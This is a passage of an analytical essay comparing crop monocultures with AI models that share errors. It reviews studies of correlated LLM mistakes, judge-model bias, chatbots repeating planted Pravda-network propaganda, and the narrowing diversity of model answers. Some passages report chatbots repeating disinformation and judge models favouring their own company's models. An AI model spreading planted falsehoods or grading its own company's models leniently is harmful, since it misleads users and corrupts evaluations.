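Here s is the susceptible share of the crop, r is the share of susceptible plants that the disease reaches, and d is the average share of yield those infected plants lose. For American maize in 1970, s was about 0.85 and the product of r and d was about 0.19, which gives the loss of 16%. The number of varieties isn't in the formula, so it matters only if a new variety lowers s, or if resistant plants obstruct the disease and lower r.

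The three crops differed most in s. Almost every potato in Europe was susceptible in 1845, so adding another ordinary potato did not lower s. In American maize, the normal cytoplasm was still available, and using more of it would have lowered s directly. For bananas, s fell close to zero in the export trade when companies adopted Cavendish, then rose again when TR4 arrived. Susceptibility depends on the disease, so the same plants can be safe for decades and then very exposed to a new one.

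The formula also covers only crop losses. How much a loss harms people depends partly on what else they have to live on. In 1845, Belgium lost a much larger share of its potato crop than Ireland did, but fewer Belgians depended on potatoes to survive.

### Crops and models, part by part

The comparison with AI is easier to judge when broken into parts.

| Part | Crop epidemic | AI models |
| --- | --- | --- |
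| Host | The plant has the weakness and suffers the damage | The model has the weakness and its users suffer the damage |
| Pathogen | A living organism | Usually none; sometimes a person trying to manipulate the model |
| Means of spread | From plant to plant through air, soil or planting material | From one model to all its users, and then through what they write |
| Time to replace | About a year for maize, decades for potatoes and bananas | Possibly hours for the model, much longer for mistaken beliefs |
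| Evolution against the dominant type | Common | Absent for ordinary errors, likely for deliberate manipulation |

AI models resemble crops most closely in that they could share a hidden weakness. Chatbots with different names could share training text or another ingredient, as corn hybrids shared the Texas cytoplasm. If that ingredient caused a flaw, switching brands would not avoid it. The Texas cytoplasm spread without anyone wanting uniformity, because it saved each seed company money and its weakness went unnoticed until a fungus that could attack it appeared. AI companies that train on the same convenient text may be in a similar position.

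The damage is harder to see in AI, however. A farmer can see the brown leaves on blighted maize and weigh what is left of the harvest, but a chemist who gets a wrong boiling point from a chatbot cannot tell by looking at it. If an experiment then fails, the chemist may blame the equipment, and the chatbot will go on giving the same answer. A flaw in a model could therefore last longer than a comparable flaw in a crop, even though it is easier to fix once somebody finds it.

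Ireland's experience also applies to people who use AI models. A household that ate bread as well as potatoes could survive a failed potato harvest. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine and also talks to a pharmacist has a similar second source, unless the pharmacist relies on the same chatbot. A shared error therefore becomes more dangerous as people give up other sources that could help them catch it.

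The comparison between crops and AI models is weakest for the pathogen, because most wrong AI answers aren't caused by an attacker. They occur when a question exposes a gap or bias in the model, so they are more like frost damage to plants that can't tolerate cold than like disease. The National Research Council's definition of vulnerability covers such hazards too, since a uniform crop can fail in a drought or a cold spell without any disease.

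Variety gives more protection against harm that spreads than against harm that doesn't. Suppose each infected plant in a uniform field infects 1.6 others, so the disease keeps growing. If half the plants are resistant and the two types are well mixed, about half the spores land on resistant plants. Each infected plant then infects only 0.8 others, and the outbreak dies out. The resistant plants have therefore protected their susceptible neighbours too. But a frost would still kill every plant that can't tolerate cold. Likewise, if half of a chatbot's users switch to one without its error, the other half still get the wrong answer. In these cases, variety reduces the damage roughly in proportion to the share of plants or users that avoid the harm, without the extra benefit of blocking contagion.

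An error can keep spreading after it leaves the chatbot. A user may put a false claim in a report, a colleague may copy it, and a developer may train the next model on the result. People who recognize the error can interrupt this chain, much as resistant plants do in an epidemic. But this spread is slower than the initial exposure. One model can mislead millions of people on the day of its release, whereas the blight took about two years to get from the southern states to Minnesota.

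Even so, a widespread error becomes a crisis only if many people act on it at about the same time. The maize fungus needed warm, wet weather across a large area. For chatbots, the equivalent condition might be an epidemic or a bank run, when huge numbers of people ask the same urgent question in the same week. A mistake about an obscure solvent, by contrast, could stay in every model for years and harm only a few laboratories.

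Replacing a faulty AI model is usually faster than replacing a crop variety. A company that runs a model on its own servers can install a corrected version within hours, while a seed company needs at least one growing season. American maize recovered quickly because breeders still had normal cytoplasm and knew how to detassel by hand. But users who have downloaded a model may keep the old version, as farmers do with crops. The National Research Council reports that experts stopped recommending a wheat called Sonalika because it was susceptible to leaf rust, but Indian farmers kept growing it. Withdrawing a model also doesn't correct any false beliefs people already got from it.

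A pathogen can adapt to whatever its host does, which is a serious problem for plant breeders. In the mid-twentieth century, breeders worked hard to use 11 resistance genes from the wild Mexican potato, but the blight pathogen quickly overcame this kind of resistance, according to *Late blight resistance of Julius Kühn Institute pre-breeding potato clones* (2026).

Unlike a factual error, a seller trying to trick a popular chatbot can adapt by trying something new each time the company blocks a trick. The seller gains more from a successful trick when more people use the chatbot, just as race T benefited when farmers planted more corn with Texas cytoplasm. A human attacker may even adapt faster than a fungus, which has to wait for a useful mutation.

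A widely planted crop can give a pathogen an advantage without having caused it to evolve. The Irish blight came from abroad rather than evolving to attack the Lumper, and nearly all European potatoes had no defence against it. Haridas and colleagues do not know when race T arose, so it may have existed before Texas maize was common. Even if it did, the vast area of susceptible maize gave it an enormous advantage.

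### The claim that the epidemics support

Crop epidemics provide very little evidence about whether shared models push out minority knowledge. The Lumper displaced the potatoes that Irish counties had favoured in 1812, but it did so in good years, before the blight arrived. Those older potatoes would probably have died of blight too. To find out whether AI is displacing knowledge, researchers have to look at what models leave out and what people stop using.

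Resistance breeding gives a reason to care about rare plants. The genes that later protected potatoes came from a wild plant that European farmers had never grown, and the gene in Australia's new banana also came from the wild. Nobody could have known in advance which plants would matter. Neglected knowledge may also prove useful in ways nobody can predict, but that doesn't show that people are losing it.

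The epidemics are more useful for the claim that shared models make people err together. They show that a shared weakness can cause large, simultaneous losses, that it can go unnoticed among products with different names, and that competition between suppliers may spread it. But they can't show whether today's AI models have such a weakness. American seed catalogues offered a wide choice of hybrids in 1969, but exposing those hybrids to race T would have shown that most were sensitive to the same toxin. The equivalent test for AI is to give the same questions to models from different companies and compare which ones each model gets wrong.

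## Whether models from different companies fail independently

Engineers ran a similar test on ordinary software long before chatbots existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority's output counts. The method assumes that programs written by different people fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

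### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more. Six never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But on some inputs as many as eight programs failed together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports 1,255 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with the 127 expected if failures had been independent.

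Knight and Leveson had suspected this, because people tend to make mistakes at the same difficult points even when they work alone. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Later experiments also found that different versions of a program failed at the same time.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test whole programs. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. At least two of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing supplier helped only a little, as 65% of pairs of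 imperfect programs from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems.

The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the first circle has a radius of 13 and the second a radius of 5, so a program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points don't fit in a circle of radius 6. The mistake was avoidable, since none of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any input.

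Majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program that caused more than half of all the failures. The worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

For LLMs, the largest comparison is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses models' answers to multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects from two public leaderboards, Stanford University's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

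For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. They ignored correct answers because any two accurate models will agree on many of those. A HELM question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. Most Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, which makes chance matches rarer.

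| Question set | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer by chance | Same wrong answer observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |

Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than chance predicts.

These percentages don't show how often two models are wrong together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore measures how often both models are wrong when at least one is, and how often they then give the same wrong answer. If, for example, the first figure is 50% and the second is 60%, the two models give the same wrong answer in 30% of the cases where at least one is wrong. In the other 70%, a person who asked both would see them disagree and could look further.

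Kim and colleagues also examined which pairs of models were most likely to make the same errors. On HELM, when two models of average accuracy from different companies were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added 13.5, even across companies. Company mattered more on Hugging Face, where it added 6.6 points and a shared base architecture added 7.6, compared with 5 for the same increase in accuracy. On both datasets, people who pick the two best models from different companies get less independence than they might expect.

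Such matches distort tests in which one model marks another. Suppose a judge model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and a weaker model gets those 20 and another 20 wrong. The weaker model's true score is 60. If the two give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 20 questions they both miss, the judge marks those 12 as correct and awards a score of 72. A model better than the judge loses points, because the judge marks some of its correct answers as wrong. Kim and colleagues found both effects, and some judges inflated scores especially for models from their own company. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that organisations may mistake such agreement for independent confirmation.

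In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had picked its interviewees at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would have got none. Some of those applicants may have suited none of the jobs. When the researchers simulated actual hiring, firms got the best employees by using the latest model from each AI company. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

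### Hard questions, tempting answers and faulty tests

The comparison with chance assumes that a mistaken model picks among the wrong options at random, but people favor some wrong answers over others. Someone who gets the capital of Australia wrong is far more likely to say Sydney than Perth. If 80% of mistaken people say Sydney and the rest split evenly between two other cities, two mistaken strangers will agree 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), more than the models' 60% on HELM. Kim and colleagues had no human answers to the same questions, so we can't tell from their results whether models' mistakes are more alike than people's.

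Jo, working with Raghavan and one of Kim's co-authors, reanalysed both question sets, adjusting for difficulty. They used the models' answers to estimate how tempting each option was, then tested whether models still agreed more than that would explain. On HELM, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. On Hugging Face, some excess agreement remained, concentrated among models from related families and developers.

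This correction can also hide real uniformity. If every model had learned the same false fact from the same web page, the question would look hard, and the calculation would attribute their agreement to its difficulty. Jo and colleagues showed this by analysing OpenAI's models on their own. The models seemed almost independent, but the excess agreement reappeared when the researchers added other companies' models for comparison. HELM may therefore contain little monoculture, or so much that the method can't detect it.

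This dispute matters little to a person seeking a second opinion, because hearing "Sydney" from two models is misleading whatever the reason. It matters more for choosing a remedy. If the question is hard for everybody, checking with a person may be no better than checking with another model, but if the models share a gap in their training text, almost any source outside that text could help.

Models sometimes agree on a "wrong" answer because the test is flawed and their answer is right. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models on questions that Hugging Face uses. All 37 missed 160 of the questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and six of those seven had an incorrect answer key or more than one correct option. Bradley considers such cases exceptional, but across thousands of ordinary errors, every pair of models also matched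 more often than chance predicts.

However, a few faulty questions could make accurate models look more alike. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and the answer key is wrong for 20 of them. Two models both answer those 20 correctly, and their errors on the other 980 are independent and random. If each model gets 40% of the 980 wrong, the two give the same answer on 41% of the questions the test marks wrong for both. If each gets only 10% wrong, that figure rises to 78%. The more accurate models are just as independent, but they make so few real mistakes that the faulty questions make up most of the errors they appear to share. This could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement that Kim and colleagues found, though nobody has measured how much.

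Another problem is that the multiple-choice format can itself produce errors. Bradley repeatedly gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, nine reading questions without the passages they referred to. On three of them, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. Some of its strong preferences persisted when Bradley also removed the question and left only the options. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested 24 models and found that the largest pattern in their errors, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali reordered the options, the errors followed the letter. The pattern depended mostly on one very small model, and only a marginal excess remained after Ali corrected for it. A chatbot user who types an ordinary question, without answer options, would never encounter this kind of error.

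### Three models forecasting the same events

Forecasting avoids some of these problems because there are no answer options to attract a guess. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, whose outcomes were already known. Spiro defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, so Spiro described the three as "a single oracle with noise". By the effective-number formula, they would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

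But both errors in a pair subtract the same outcome, and this alone can produce a very high correlation. Two forecasters who always say 50% have an error of −0.5 whenever the answer is yes and +0.5 whenever it is no, so their errors correlate perfectly even though they have shown no opinion about anything. The same can happen with forecasts that have nothing in common. If two forecasters' numbers are unrelated to each other and to the outcome, and vary equally, the correlation between their errors is

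**variance of outcomes / (variance of outcomes + variance of forecasts)**

When half the outcomes are yes, their variance is 0.25. Forecasts picked at random from 0 to 1 have a variance of about 0.083. The two variances add up to about 0.333, so the result is 0.25 / 0.333, or 0.75.

| Two hypothetical forecasters | Correlation between their errors |
| --- | --- |
| Both always say 50% | 1.00 |
| One always says 30%, the other always says 60% | 1.00 |
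| Both know the true odds of every event | 1.00 |
| Each picks a number at random | 0.75 |

The models in the study were much better than random, so the table doesn't explain how they reached 0.77. But it does show that 0.77 alone is not evidence of shared mistakes. Forecasters who knew the odds perfectly would score even higher, because nobody can predict which way a fair coin will land. Averaging such forecasts would still remove little of the error, as the effective number indicates, but the reason could be that the events are unpredictable.

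Spiro contrasts the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, a range taken from a 2014 paper about other forecasts. A fair comparison would have individual people, about as accurate as the models, answer the same 568 questions with the same information, and would apply the same formula to their forecasts. It should also calculate correlations separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no. The outcome is the same within each group, so it can't create a correlation, and the random forecasters in the table would score zero. People and models who had read the same news would still make similar forecasts for good reasons, so the human figures are needed for comparison.

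The models may also have learned some of the results in training, whereas people on Metaculus forecast events before they happened. Spiro marked 27% of the questions as likely leaks because all three models were extremely confident and correct about them. Excluding these questions raised the correlation slightly, to 0.78.

All three models overestimated the chance of yes, Claude by 7 percentage points, GPT-4o by 12 and Gemini by 14, so switching between them would not have removed the bias. This is better evidence for a shared fault, but it is still weak, because if each model were independently as likely to lean one way as the other, all three would lean the same way a quarter of the time.

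### Tests on newer models

Companies have since replaced most of the models in these studies. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested more recent ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among 15 models, the average error correlation on a mixed set of questions was 0.53 for models from the same company and 0.46 for models from different companies. On a harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading LLM judges from different companies. This was twice the average in their main group and about the same as the 0.40 between two Gemini models. The correlation between a leading judge and an open-weight one, whose files anyone can download, was only 0.07. More independent models exist, but they are often less accurate.

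Chen argues that correlations between pairs of models don't show how often all the models are wrong, which is what matters most to someone who consults many of them. Two imaginary groups of three models, each facing four equally common types of question, show why.

| Type of question | Models that fail in group 1 | Models that fail in group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | A, B and C | None |
| Second | A only | A and B |
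| Third | B only | A and C |
| Fourth | C only | B and C |

In both groups, each model fails on half the questions, and any two models fail together on a quarter, as independent models would. The correlation between every pair is therefore zero. Pairwise correlations can't be used to tell the groups apart, even though all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in group 1 and on none in group 2.

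Chen gave 67 models from 21 developers a set of competition mathematics problems. Every model attempted 330 of them, and all 67 got the same 17 (5.2%) wrong. A calculation based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted about seven such shared failures. Errors in the test could explain part of the gap. The best of these models can solve very hard problems, so some of the 17 may have a faulty answer key, or the automatic marker may have rejected correct answers because of their format. Chen had already replaced one marking program whose figure for a model's accuracy was off by 26 percentage points.

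Multiple-choice tests can also make shared ignorance look rarer than it is. If 67 models know nothing about a four-option question and guess independently, the chance that all of them get it wrong is about 4 in a billion. When Chen removed the answer options from a set of graduate-level science questions, the share that every model got wrong rose to 12.7%. This figure may be closer to what people experience in ordinary use, since they rarely give a chatbot four options.

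*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of the 3,000 questions. Four independent models with equal error rates would share that many errors only if each was wrong about 49% of the time, little better than tossing a coin. A user who compared all four models' answers would have had no warning of those 172 errors, though some of the scripts may be obscure enough to mislead anyone.

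*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found the opposite of the pattern that Kim and colleagues found. It scored how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. The scores of the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12, while the correlations among the weaker models averaged 0.90. However, these scores measure the size of an error, so they can't show whether two models made the same one. Together, the 2026 tests suggest that leading models from different companies still share many errors, but how many depends heavily on the task.

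### Too similar and too different

Some critics worry about the opposite of monoculture, which researchers call model multiplicity. If many equally accurate models make different predictions about the same person, whether that person gets a job or loan may depend on which model the employer or bank happens to use. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025), Gorecki and Hardt tested for both problems with 50 language models, six prediction tasks and four ways of wording the prompt.

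They found some support for each worry, but neither problem was dominant. The models were similar to one another, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Both can be true because someone rejected by two models that usually agree may still be accepted by a third. Rewording the prompt also produced some variety within a single model. The result is less bleak than that of the simulated interviews by Kim and colleagues, in which every firm had to turn away three-quarters of applicants.

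Complete exclusion is rare, which is reassuring for applicants who can try many employers. It is less reassuring for chatbot users, because few people ask more than one chatbot the same question.

### Why models might fail alike

The indirect evidence best supports shared training text as the reason models make the same errors, since one widespread mistake in that text can reach every model. Spiro found that the models' errors resembled those human forecasters made before ChatGPT, which is consistent with this explanation, though the finding rests on only five categories of question. Shared text would also explain why larger, more accurate models agree more, if they have learned more of the same material. But Kim and colleagues could not test this because companies seldom publish their training data.

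A second possible cause is training on human preferences, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to earn higher ratings. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, found that a model's output can be much narrower than its training data. For example, a model may write only positive reviews of a book that received mixed ones. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, the narrowing was worse in models trained on human feedback, and raising the temperature didn't fix it. If raters at different companies like the same kinds of answers, this training would make the companies' models more similar.

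Preference training could explain similarities where no answer is wrong. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 44 models to pick any word, and they chose "serendipity" 41% of the time. The Allen School (2026), the University of Washington's computer science school, reports that different models also give similar answers to creative requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Hard questions and faulty answer keys can't explain these matches, so the models must have acquired similar habits. It is less clear that preference training makes models share factual errors, because raters who like a cheerful tone have no particular reason to prefer a false answer.

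Models can also learn from one another. In 2023, Stanford researchers built a model called Alpaca by training an existing model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Developers may also train on another model's output unintentionally, when they collect web pages written by chatbots. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed. They knew of no public link between the two. Common ancestry or copied training material could produce such a match, but it is impossible to tell which from the answers alone. The models' names don't help either, just as the names of corn hybrids didn't show which ones shared the Texas cytoplasm.

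The students in the 1986 experiment had no common training on preferences and did not copy each other, yet their programs failed together. Some shared errors therefore come from the difficulty of the task, and would remain if every company trained its model on different text. To separate the causes, researchers would have to train models that differ in only one respect. Bommasani and colleagues did this with small models, but it would be extremely expensive with the largest ones.

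### Planted falsehoods

Auditors can test the effect of a shared source more directly with deliberate propaganda, because they know which false claims to look for. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit of ten chatbots. NewsGuard tested them on 15 false claims from the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. Each chatbot received three prompts about each claim: a neutral question, a leading question and a request from someone trying to spread it. About a third of the 450 answers repeated the false claim, and every chatbot repeated at least one.

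*LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) found far less repetition. Only 5% of 416 answers from four chatbots repeated Russian disinformation. About 8% referred to the Pravda network, often to point out that its claims were false or disputed. The researchers suggest that chatbots cite the network mainly when reliable sites have published little on a subject. The 5% rate isn't directly comparable with NewsGuard's, because the studies used different claims and prompts, and NewsGuard included prompts meant to encourage a false answer. Those prompts also make NewsGuard's figure a poor estimate of how often ordinary users receive propaganda.

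Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so several can repeat the same claim because they found the same page. This is the easiest form of shared error to fix, since a company can block the page without retraining its model.

An average rate also doesn't show whether chatbots repeat the same falsehoods. Suppose each of ten chatbots repeats five of 15 false claims. If they all repeat the same five, someone who checks one of those claims with all ten will get no warning. If each chatbot's five are chosen independently at random, the chance that all ten repeat a particular claim is about 1 in 59,000, and someone who asks several will almost always find one that disagrees.

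## Whether the range of knowledge in model answers is narrowing

Auditors can count how often chatbots repeat a known false claim, but omissions are harder to count because an answer doesn't show what it leaves out. Researchers therefore compare large numbers of answers with a broader source, such as web pages, reference lists or people's own answers. Their conclusions depend heavily on which source they choose.

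### Counting claims in 1.7 million answers

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Dustin Wright and colleagues compared 27 models, released between late 2022 and August 2025, with web pages across 155 topics. Most topics were people and events from 12 countries, such as the Falklands War, and the rest were general, such as nuclear weapons and marriage.

Each of the 27 models answered 200 prompts on each of 155 topics, worded like real users' requests. It answered every prompt twice, once from what it had learned in training and once with extracts from web pages added to the prompt, a method called retrieval. This produced about 1.7 million answers.

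Another model split the answers into 70 million claims, about 41 per answer. Wright and colleagues then grouped claims as having the same meaning if each implied the other. They scored the groups by Hill–Shannon diversity, the number of equally common groups that would be just as diverse.

The researchers cut the models' samples until each covered the same share of what its model tends to write. Comparing equal numbers of claims would understate the diversity of a varied source, because its rare claims show up only in a larger sample. The researchers estimated the share covered mainly from claims that occurred only once. If 200 of 1,000 sampled claims occur once, about one in five further claims would probably be new, so the sample covers about 80%.

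### More varied than before, but less varied than the web

Diversity rose from older to newer models in three of the four families tested, but not in Qwen, a Chinese family. GPT-5's diversity score was more than five times that of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released a year earlier. Models' answers on these topics have therefore not been steadily narrowing, but every model scored lower than the top 40 Google results for the same topics.

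| Source | Average Hill–Shannon diversity |
| --- | --- |
| Typical model without retrieval | 940 |
| Typical model with retrieval | 1,596 |
| Best model (GPT-5) | 2,621 |
| Top 40 search results | 3,110 |

The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gives at least 18.7% less varied information than Google. This reverses the paper's comparison, in which search is 18.7% more varied than GPT-5. That makes GPT-5 15.7% less varied than search. The true gap is probably larger, because the samples covered a smaller share of what is on the web than of what the models write.

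Few people read 40 web pages about one topic, and nobody reads 200 answers, so the comparison is about what a population would see if each person asked in their own way. It doesn't show that one person learns less from an answer than from the one or two pages they would otherwise have opened.

Retrieval raised the typical score by about 70%, with the largest gains for general topics and topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China. Wright and colleagues ran their searches from the US, and retrieval helped more for countries whose topics brought up more varied pages. A chatbot that searches the web can therefore have the same gaps as its search engine.

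Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. Among models whose size is public, the estimated diversity scores were about 1,130 for small models, 910 for medium ones and 724 for large ones. The researchers suspect that large models memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same statements more often. If so, a more capable model won't automatically give a wider range of information.

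The study also compared models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. The answers reflected the English articles significantly more for five of the eight countries, and the local articles significantly more for none. All the prompts were in English, so prompts in the local languages might give different results. If an English article was longer, it would also contain more claims for the answers to match. Even so, the finding suggests that an English speaker who asks about another country will mostly get information already in English sources.

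### Errors, details and missing topics

False claims raise Hill–Shannon diversity as much as true ones do, so a higher score isn't always an improvement. Wright and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so they can't tell how much of the rise over time came from true claims. Smaller models usually make more mistakes, which may explain some of their extra variety. Web pages contain errors too, so it's also unclear how much of the gap between models and search comes from true claims.

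Extra detail can also raise the score. "Argentina invaded the Falklands on 2 April 1982" implies "Argentina invaded the Falklands in 1982", but not the reverse, so the method counts them as two claims. A model that supplies more dates and figures can therefore score higher even if its answers give the same account from the same point of view.

The choice of topics matters most for minority knowledge. The researchers picked country topics only if the English Wikipedia article had a quality rating of at least "C". This ensured that plenty of information was available, but it excluded obscure subjects, like the mountain method of storing grain, on which models are most likely to have gaps.

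In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) counted only valid answers to deal with the problem of errors. They asked ten models for stories about well-known members of various professions, then checked the names against Wikipedia's lists. Together, the models named between 2% and 24% of the people listed, depending on the profession. When asked ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, leading models gave Euclid's proof every time, although mathematicians know at least 200 others.

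Low coverage is not always a fault. Someone who asks for a well-known chemist doesn't want an obscure one. Also, 100 stories about one person each could cover at most a tenth of a list of 1,000 people. People might also name the same few scientists, but the study didn't test this.

Models could provide information that they rarely included by default, but users had to know to ask for it. In ten ordinary answers, models gave an average of between 1.9 and 4 different valid names. Every model gave more when the researchers asked for ten people at once or kept asking for another. Such requests can also produce errors. When Kirsten and colleagues repeatedly asked for someone new and excluded all the names already given, 22% of attempts produced no new valid name. One older model, Qwen 2.5, produced mostly invalid names.

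### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured the similarity of whole answers in *Artificial Hivemind* and reached a gloomier conclusion. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as requests for slogans and metaphors, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They reported results for 25 of the models in detail.

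An embedding model turned each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers that roughly represents the answer's meaning. The similarity between two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if the answers have little in common.

When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

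In the paper's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They reported that the answers "form just two primary clusters", a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Even when they used min-p sampling, a way of choosing words meant to increase variety, 61.2% of pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that developers need to change how they train models.

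A year later, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) challenged all three parts of this argument: the two clusters, the comparison with unrelated answers, and the need for new training.

### One river and many smaller streams

The claim about two clusters came from a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues made the same kind of plot with answers from 15 newer models and found that it captured only 25–41% of the variation. Three methods that used the full embeddings all found more than two clusters.

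They also had a model, Claude Fable 5, read every answer about time and record what the answer compared time to. They did this for their own 750 answers and for 2,150 that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them.

| Time compared to | Share of answers, 15 newer models | Share of answers, 43 original models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
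| A weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

Some answers offered several metaphors, so they can count in more than one row. The second cluster was therefore only one of many minor ideas, and it wasn't the second most common in the original data.

But this correction doesn't make the answers look much more varied. In the newer data, all the comparisons together had an effective number of 6.23, but much of that variety came from 132 answers that listed several metaphors for the user to choose from. Among the 617 answers that gave just one, 85.1% used a river and the effective number was 1.86, below the 2 that two equal clusters would give.

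Answers from the same model were also more alike for time than for any of the 11 other topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested, which included love, food and friendship. The river example is real, but models are generally less uniform than it suggests.

### A stricter comparison

Answers to unrelated requests are a weak baseline because two answers to the same request, such as two metaphors about time, share a subject, some vocabulary and a format even if their ideas have nothing in common. Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, compared with about 0.11 for answers to unrelated requests.

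Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, so a score that high doesn't prove that two answers express the same idea. Jiang and colleagues found that 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8, still about two to three times that share. Models repeated themselves more than the shared request alone would explain, but the weak baseline made the effect look much larger than it was.

Embeddings are even worse at distinguishing factual claims. Wright and colleagues found a similarity of 0.94 between "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added. When they applied the Hivemind measure to the model answers they had collected, the differences between large and small models disappeared, as did the benefit of retrieval and most of the improvement over time. So the two studies disagree about whether variety is growing partly because they measured different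 things. Counting distinct claims is the better way to measure variety in knowledge, since a claim and its denial can't both be true.

### Asking for something less obvious

The third dispute was about whether variety requires a change in training. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the failure of min-p sampling is little evidence about other methods, especially since the human ratings its inventors collected don't show that it increases variety.

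They tried changing the prompt instead. One version asked the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to work out what most models would write and then do something different. All five new wordings generally raised the embedding measures of variety. The most effective ones reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers the labelling model could classify.

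It is less clear that prompting produced more ideas. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4, which could be due to chance. The share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify also rose, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Those answers might have been original or confusing, and the researchers didn't test whether quality suffered.

Even so, prompting takes little effort, and a company can add such instructions without its users having to do anything. Prompting may get a chatbot to mention a storage method that it usually leaves out, but it can't supply one that the model never learned.

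### Whether people are more varied

Calling models homogeneous implies a comparison, most relevantly with people. The river metaphor is at least as old as the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so people might choose it nearly as often as models do. Jiang and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. Schaeffer and colleagues paid for a small set through crowdsourcing but discarded it because they suspected that a model had written most of the submissions.

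In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) instead used prompts from a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They gave 390 of these prompts, in 13 languages, to 23 models that anyone can download.

| Two answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
| --- | --- |
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From different models | 0.750 |
| From different people | 0.657 |

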